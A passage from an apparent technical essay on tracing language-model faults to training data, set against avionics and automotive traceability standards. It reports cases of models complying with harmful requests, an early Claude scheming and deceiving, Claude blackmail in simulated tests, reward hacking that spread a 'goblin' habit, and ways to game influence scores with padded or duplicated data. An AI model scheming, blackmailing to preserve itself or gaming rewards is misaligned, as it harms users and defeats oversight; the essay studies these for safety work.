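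Someone can also shape the data so that an honest calculation gives a misleading score. Leaving out a record has much less effect when near-copies of it remain, as in the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, so a supplier could hide a text's influence by including it several times with small changes. A supplier could also surround one harmful sentence with a page of harmless text, which dilutes the document's average score. If a developer paid suppliers according to their influence scores, they would have a motive to raise those scores instead.

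A proof of training data doesn't protect against this, because the copies and the padding really were in the training set. Searching for near-copies before scoring, and scoring them as one group, would handle the simplest cases. Retraining without the whole group would test the link, but only if someone has identified the group.

### What a reviewer can read in code

A developer might fairly object that this is too much to require, because nobody proves a requirements trace. A person reads the two linked items and decides that they belong together, and can be wrong.

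A reviewer can see what the overspeed function does by reading its code. Line 3 contains the comparison `previous > 340`, so the reviewer knows without running anything that deleting it would let a single stray reading switch on the flag. The reviewer can also look for every other line that sets the flag, and will find the forgotten lamp check on lines 7 and 8. If someone had linked these two lines to LLR-3, the reviewer could show from the code that the link is wrong, and a colleague who disagreed could read the same lines.

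The pedestrian detector has no separate set of weights for missed bicycles. Removing the 40 images from its training data changes every weight a little, whereas deleting lines 7 and 8 leaves the rest of the function unchanged.

A reviewer can still read the data. They can look at the 40 images, see that each shows a person with a bicycle labelled as background, and conclude that the images could well have taught the detector to ignore such people. This is much better than a bare list of scores, but it only makes the link plausible, in the way that a shared word makes a passage look relevant to a text search. The reviewer would find the images just as convincing if the developer had added them to the folder after training. The reviewer would also see nothing suspicious in a zebra crossing or a sequence of numbers.

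The retraining test therefore does a job that reading does in conventional software, and it is not an extra standard of proof for machine learning alone. How many retrainings an assessor should demand is a separate question. A handful might be enough when the effect is large and has a plausible explanation, since four runs in each arm can reveal a four-point change. Small effects with no visible reason behind them need the most runs, and they are also the cases where a reviewer's own judgement is least useful.

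## Using partial traces in fault investigation and in a safety argument

Engineers looking for the cause of a fault can use links that an assessor would reject. A false link in a certification record gives false assurance, but in an investigation it wastes one experiment, as long as somebody tries the fix before believing the link. Since 2025, developers and researchers have published several cases in which they traced an unwanted behaviour of a language model to its training. They tested the suspected cause thoroughly in one of these cases and hardly at all in others.

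### Harmful answers from mislabelled pairs

The best-tested case is OLMo 2, a language model whose developer, AllenAI, publishes the model's training data and saved versions. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied the version with 7 billion weights before and after *preference training*, in which each example contains a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one, and training makes answers like the accepted one more likely. The model refused harmful requests before this stage and mostly refused them afterwards. But when a harmful request also contained a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words", the preference-trained model complied in 7.63% of attempts. Standard safety tests leave out such instructions, although users routinely add them.

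To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared the internal values of one layer, averaged over an answer, for different answers to the same prompt:

$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-), \qquad v_b = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0).$$

In the first difference, $r_d^+$ and $r_d^-$ are the accepted and rejected answers to the training prompt $p_d$. In the second, $r_1$ is the harmful answer that the preference-trained model gave to the test prompt $p$, and $r_0$ is the earlier model's refusal. The researchers averaged $v_b$ over 150 test prompts and ranked every training pair by how closely the direction of its $v_d$ matched that of the average.

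All these values come from the model before preference training, so the score is an informed guess about what each pair would teach and can't measure what the training did. Ranking all 378,341 pairs took 12 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. AllenAI had collected answers from 20 language models and used one of them, GPT-4o, to grade them all, and for these requests GPT-4o had wrongly graded compliance above refusal. Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the preference training. The harmful response rate fell to 2.86%, compared with 6.67% when they removed 30,000 random pairs instead.

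The error bars come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out training noise. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs produced rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%, which gives a rough idea of that noise. A fall to 2.86% is far outside this range, but a difference of 0.2 points between two ranking methods is too small to distinguish from noise.

More than a third of the behaviour remained after the removal, so the 30,000 pairs don't fully explain it. Removing every pair from the four source models that the ranking pointed to most strongly left the rate at 2.33%. Removing the four that a variant of the ranking identified left it at 1.17%. Removing whole source models probably took out much more data, but a developer can drop a source model more easily than review 30,000 pairs.

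### Borrowed text, a missing dataset and a reward

Some behaviour is so peculiar that engineers can find its source by searching. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic describes an early version of Claude Opus 4 that sometimes behaved as if it had instructions to protect the interests of Jones Foods, a chicken producer that researchers had invented for a scenario in an earlier study of Claude. The behaviour appeared mostly when a prompt used the study's format for private reasoning or asked about animal welfare.

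The engineers believe the cause was about 150,000 published transcripts from the study. These entered the pretraining data without the opening instructions that explained the fiction, and the model learned to make up the missing part. The invented name identified the source almost as directly as a comment containing REQ_123 identifies a requirement.

The engineers added a dataset in which Claude saw the study's prompts and learned to answer as an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had. This largely but not completely stopped the behaviour. Nobody reported removing the transcripts and retraining. Anthropic now also puts a machine-readable marker in transcripts it publishes so developers can filter them out.

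Another fault in the same model came partly from missing data. Early versions obeyed harmful system prompts, the instructions a business customer sets for the model, and would, for example, help a user buy fentanyl on the dark web. During the investigation, the engineers discovered that they had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. An attribution method ranks the data that a model was trained on, so it could not have listed this dataset. A table linking each requirement to the data meant to teach it would have shown an empty row, much as a forward trace should have for the Mars Polar Lander. However, Anthropic doesn't think the omission was the only cause, and its engineers needed several different changes to the training.

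The cause can also lie outside the data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Engineers noticed that a playful "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

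The habit spread to answers without that personality, and many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the words. OpenAI describes a likely loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training data for later models. If so, an attribution method that ranked the fine-tuning data could have found the right examples but missed the reward that produced them.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the engineers found the cause. The model shipped with an instruction in its coding tool to avoid goblins. The post explains the cause convincingly but gives no results for a model trained after both corrections, so the fix is untested.

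The weakest of these cases concerns the most serious behaviour, blackmail by Claude models in simulated tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic's belief that the source was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The Next Web (2026) calls this, on one reading, "the simplest possible explanation". It still needs testing, and removing all such text from a web corpus to do so would be very hard. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on stories about villains did not reliably make models misbehave, which is a reason for caution.

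Anthropic's best remedy was to teach Claude why the behaviour was wrong, and the company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The remedy works whether or not the stories caused the behaviour, so its success isn't evidence either way.

Investigators sometimes find the data by first guessing correctly what it looks like. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that turns a model's internal values into readable text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool's output kept mentioning the foreign language well before the answer began. Researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts into English and left the answers untranslated, and they later found such training data. Anthropic's summary treats the data as the cause. The successful prediction makes that likely, though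 it is weaker evidence than a removal test.

### What a successful fix establishes

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper by Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), separates five questions that a claim about training data might answer. The OLMo 2 investigation contributes something to each.

| Question | Answer in the OLMo 2 case | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Pairs that reward compliance rank highest | Whether the same pairs should guide the next dataset |
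| What might explain it? | Automated grading preferred the wrong answer | Whether the model relied on that feature of the pairs |
| Does the link predict new cases? | The ranking used generated prompts, and the test used prompts from real users | How large a fall to expect from a given removal |
| Does changing the data help? | The rate fell from 7.63% to 2.86% | Whether the explanation is right, or the fix works elsewhere |
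| How do the data shape the computation? | Adding $v_b$ to the earlier model's internal values raised compliance from 0% to 29% | Whether preference training changes the model by the same route |

Matlin and colleagues don't require the questions to be answered in order. A developer can fix a fault without understanding its mechanism, and Anthropic's work on blackmail may be an example. A good answer to the fourth question is enough for an investigator who only needs the fault to go away. An assessor also wants to know whether the fault could return in another form, which requires answers to the second and fifth questions.

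### Predicting the effect of a data change

Change impact analysis under DO-178C uses the trace to find what a change affects, so that the team need not verify the rest again. Changing a model's training data changes all its weights, so every behaviour has to be tested again. Attribution can at most suggest which behaviours to test first and how large the change might be.

Even the size depends on which change the developer has in mind. Matlin and colleagues distinguish removing an item, changing its weight and replacing part of the mixture, and they warn that an estimate for one does not apply to another. The model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 makes the point in small numbers:

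| Change to the 10 | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|
| Remove it | −2 |
| Add a second copy | +1.2 |
| Replace it with a 6 | −1 |

Xiao and Aranguri's results show the same problem in a real model. Besides removing pairs, they swapped the labels so that the refusal became the accepted answer, and they also tried a gradient-based ranking. The figures are the harmful response rates after retraining, starting from 7.63%.

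| Pairs changed | Removed, ranked by internal values | Removed, ranked by gradients | Swapped, ranked by internal values | Swapped at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 3.75% | 6.38% | 7.68% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 3.10% | 6.33% | 5.16% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 5.78% | 1.66% | 4.96% |

A developer who stopped at 12,000 pairs would have concluded that swapping hardly works, but swapping 30,000 gave the best result in the table. With the gradient ranking, removing more pairs made the model worse again. Swapping 30,000 random pairs cut the rate by about a third. It also lowered the score on school mathematics from 72.5% to 68.5%, so random swaps probably weaken preference training in general. The swaps guided by attribution lowered accuracy by about as much. Removing pairs left the mathematics and instruction-following scores roughly unchanged.

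The amount of data changed is a poor guide to the size of the effect. In the fine-tuning experiments by Li and colleagues, a dataset in which 5% of the examples were harmful raised the share of harmful answers from 0.53% to 100% in one model. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model with 160 million weights, trained on a billion tokens of web text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a general measure of language prediction. Coalson and colleagues then penalised only the 2% of tokens that formed toxic clusters, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Classifying changes as major or minor by the share of data affected would have given the wrong result in both experiments.

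Kowal and colleagues point out that the methods that compare internal values need only the starting model, so a developer can use them to screen a proposed fine-tuning set before training on it. Since those methods sometimes failed on the faulty mathematics, a clean result justifies only a trial run, and the developer still has to test the outcome.

Developers also need to record corrections. Claude's training now includes a dataset that exists only to counter the Jones Foods transcripts. An engineer who finds it two years later, without knowing why it was added, might delete it, and the old behaviour could return. The mistake with the system-prompt dataset suggests that such losses happen. The developer can record this kind of link without influence scores, by noting which fault the dataset is meant to prevent.

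### Where attribution fits in a safety argument

Safety arguments for the most capable language models mostly rest on claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that protections such as monitoring and access limits would prevent harm even if the model behaved badly. Developers can support either claim without knowing where a behaviour came from. A behaviour's origin matters more for a third claim, that the model is not disposed to cause harm, because the developer then has to use behaviour in tests to predict behaviour nobody has seen.

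Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* covers monitoring of internal use, checks of code changes, security, test results for sabotage and for deliberately poor research, and the influence of early alignment evaluations on training. A later Anthropic system card lists a "training data review" among the primary behavioural evidence for its alignment assessment, beside reports from pilot use and automated audits. Such a review could reveal answers in the wrong language or transcripts missing their instructions without estimating how the data affected the model. In these documents and the post-mortems, developers trace origins to explain something that went wrong, but they do not require such an explanation before releasing the model.

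The Claude 4 system card shows how a safety argument works when the developer knows only part of the cause. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic thought that much of this came from excessive obedience to system prompts. After changing the training, its engineers retested the model in similar scenarios and judged that the final version was roughly in line with other deployed models. The argument depended on these retests, and they had no results from Apollo's own tests on the final model. If the engineers had been able to show that the missing dataset alone caused the behaviour, restoring it would have given them a second reason to expect that the problem would not return in untested situations.

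In Holloway and Graydon's terms, attribution would belong in the confidence argument, among the reasons to believe the main claims, while testing and protection would support the main argument. Attribution could help testers choose new tests. Once Xiao and Aranguri had found pairs that rewarded compliance with detailed harmful requests, a tester knew to add formatting instructions to the safety tests. Attribution could also check a protection that relies on redundancy, like the pair of networks in the runway-sign study. If the errors of both pedestrian detectors in a car trace to the same batch of wrong labels, the detectors are likely to miss the same person, and the developer can't count them as independent. A false alarm here does little harm, because the team can relabel the batch anyway. A finding that the errors have different sources would need much stronger evidence before anyone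 relied on it.

### Whether the benchmark applies

DO-178C starts from a complete set of requirements, which a general-purpose language model doesn't have. Its developer can't write down everything it should do when users ask for poems, tax advice and code, so most of its behavior wouldn't trace to a requirement. Every such model would fail on that standard, and an assessor would learn nothing from the result. On this view, developers should judge attribution by whether it improves their decisions.

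Matlin and colleagues make that case for pretraining. They argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it was computed for, while a property that explains the ranking can become a rule for choosing other data. They want developers to test such rules on new text against selection methods that take less compute, such as measuring how predictable the text is to a small model. Both methods would get the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the rule. If the rules from attribution don't do better, their position is wrong. They report no experiments of their own, so the comparison remains to be done.

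In the OLMo 2 study, Xiao and Aranguri also had a language model rate how toxic each answer was, and removed the pairs in which the accepted answer was rated much worse than the rejected one. Removing 30,000 pairs by this rule cut the harmful response rate to 3.61%, compared with 2.86% for their own ranking. At 3,000 pairs the rule did better, with 3.48% against 5.13%. The rule cost about $500 to apply, compared with $30 for their ranking, and they knew to look for toxic answers because they had already found the fault.

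Average usefulness isn't enough for an assessor who needs to know about one dangerous behaviour. Matlin and colleagues partly allow for this by setting limits on safety and related abilities, which are a short list of requirements. They would reject a data change that breaches these limits, however much it improves its target.

The opposing view is that test results can't show that a model is free of unrequested behaviour without an account of where its behaviour came from. The OLMo 2 case supports this view, since a tester who tried harmful requests one by one would have seen almost nothing wrong. Emergent misalignment supports it too. Testers of a language model have nothing like structural coverage to warn them of behaviour their tests missed.

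Yet most attribution methods can't give that warning either, because they start from a known behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri tried to avoid this. They took random samples of 350 user prompts and 350 training pairs, computed the similarity of every prompt's change in behaviour to every pair, and grouped the results. Without being told what to look for, the grouping brought together bold headings, longer replies to greetings, and compliance with harmful requests, each beside the pairs that would teach it. A person still had to recognise which group was dangerous. The sample also limits what can turn up. If a behaviour affects one prompt in a thousand, the chance that 350 random prompts include it is only

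$$1 - 0.999^{350} \approx 0.30.$$

The method also compares the model before and after one stage of training, so it would not reveal anything the model had already learned from the web.

ISO 26262 suggests a way between the two positions. Its traceability rule covers only safety requirements, so it does not depend on a complete description of what the product does. A developer of a general-purpose model can write similar requirements, such as refusing to help with weapons even if the system prompt asks for it. For each one, an assessor could ask which data were meant to teach it, which tests check it, and what happened when the developer removed or changed those data. The first question would have exposed Anthropic's missing dataset. The trace would still not cover unrequested behaviour, just as ISO 26262's rule does not, so the developer would have to address it with broader tests, monitoring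 in use, and protections that hold even when the model misbehaves.
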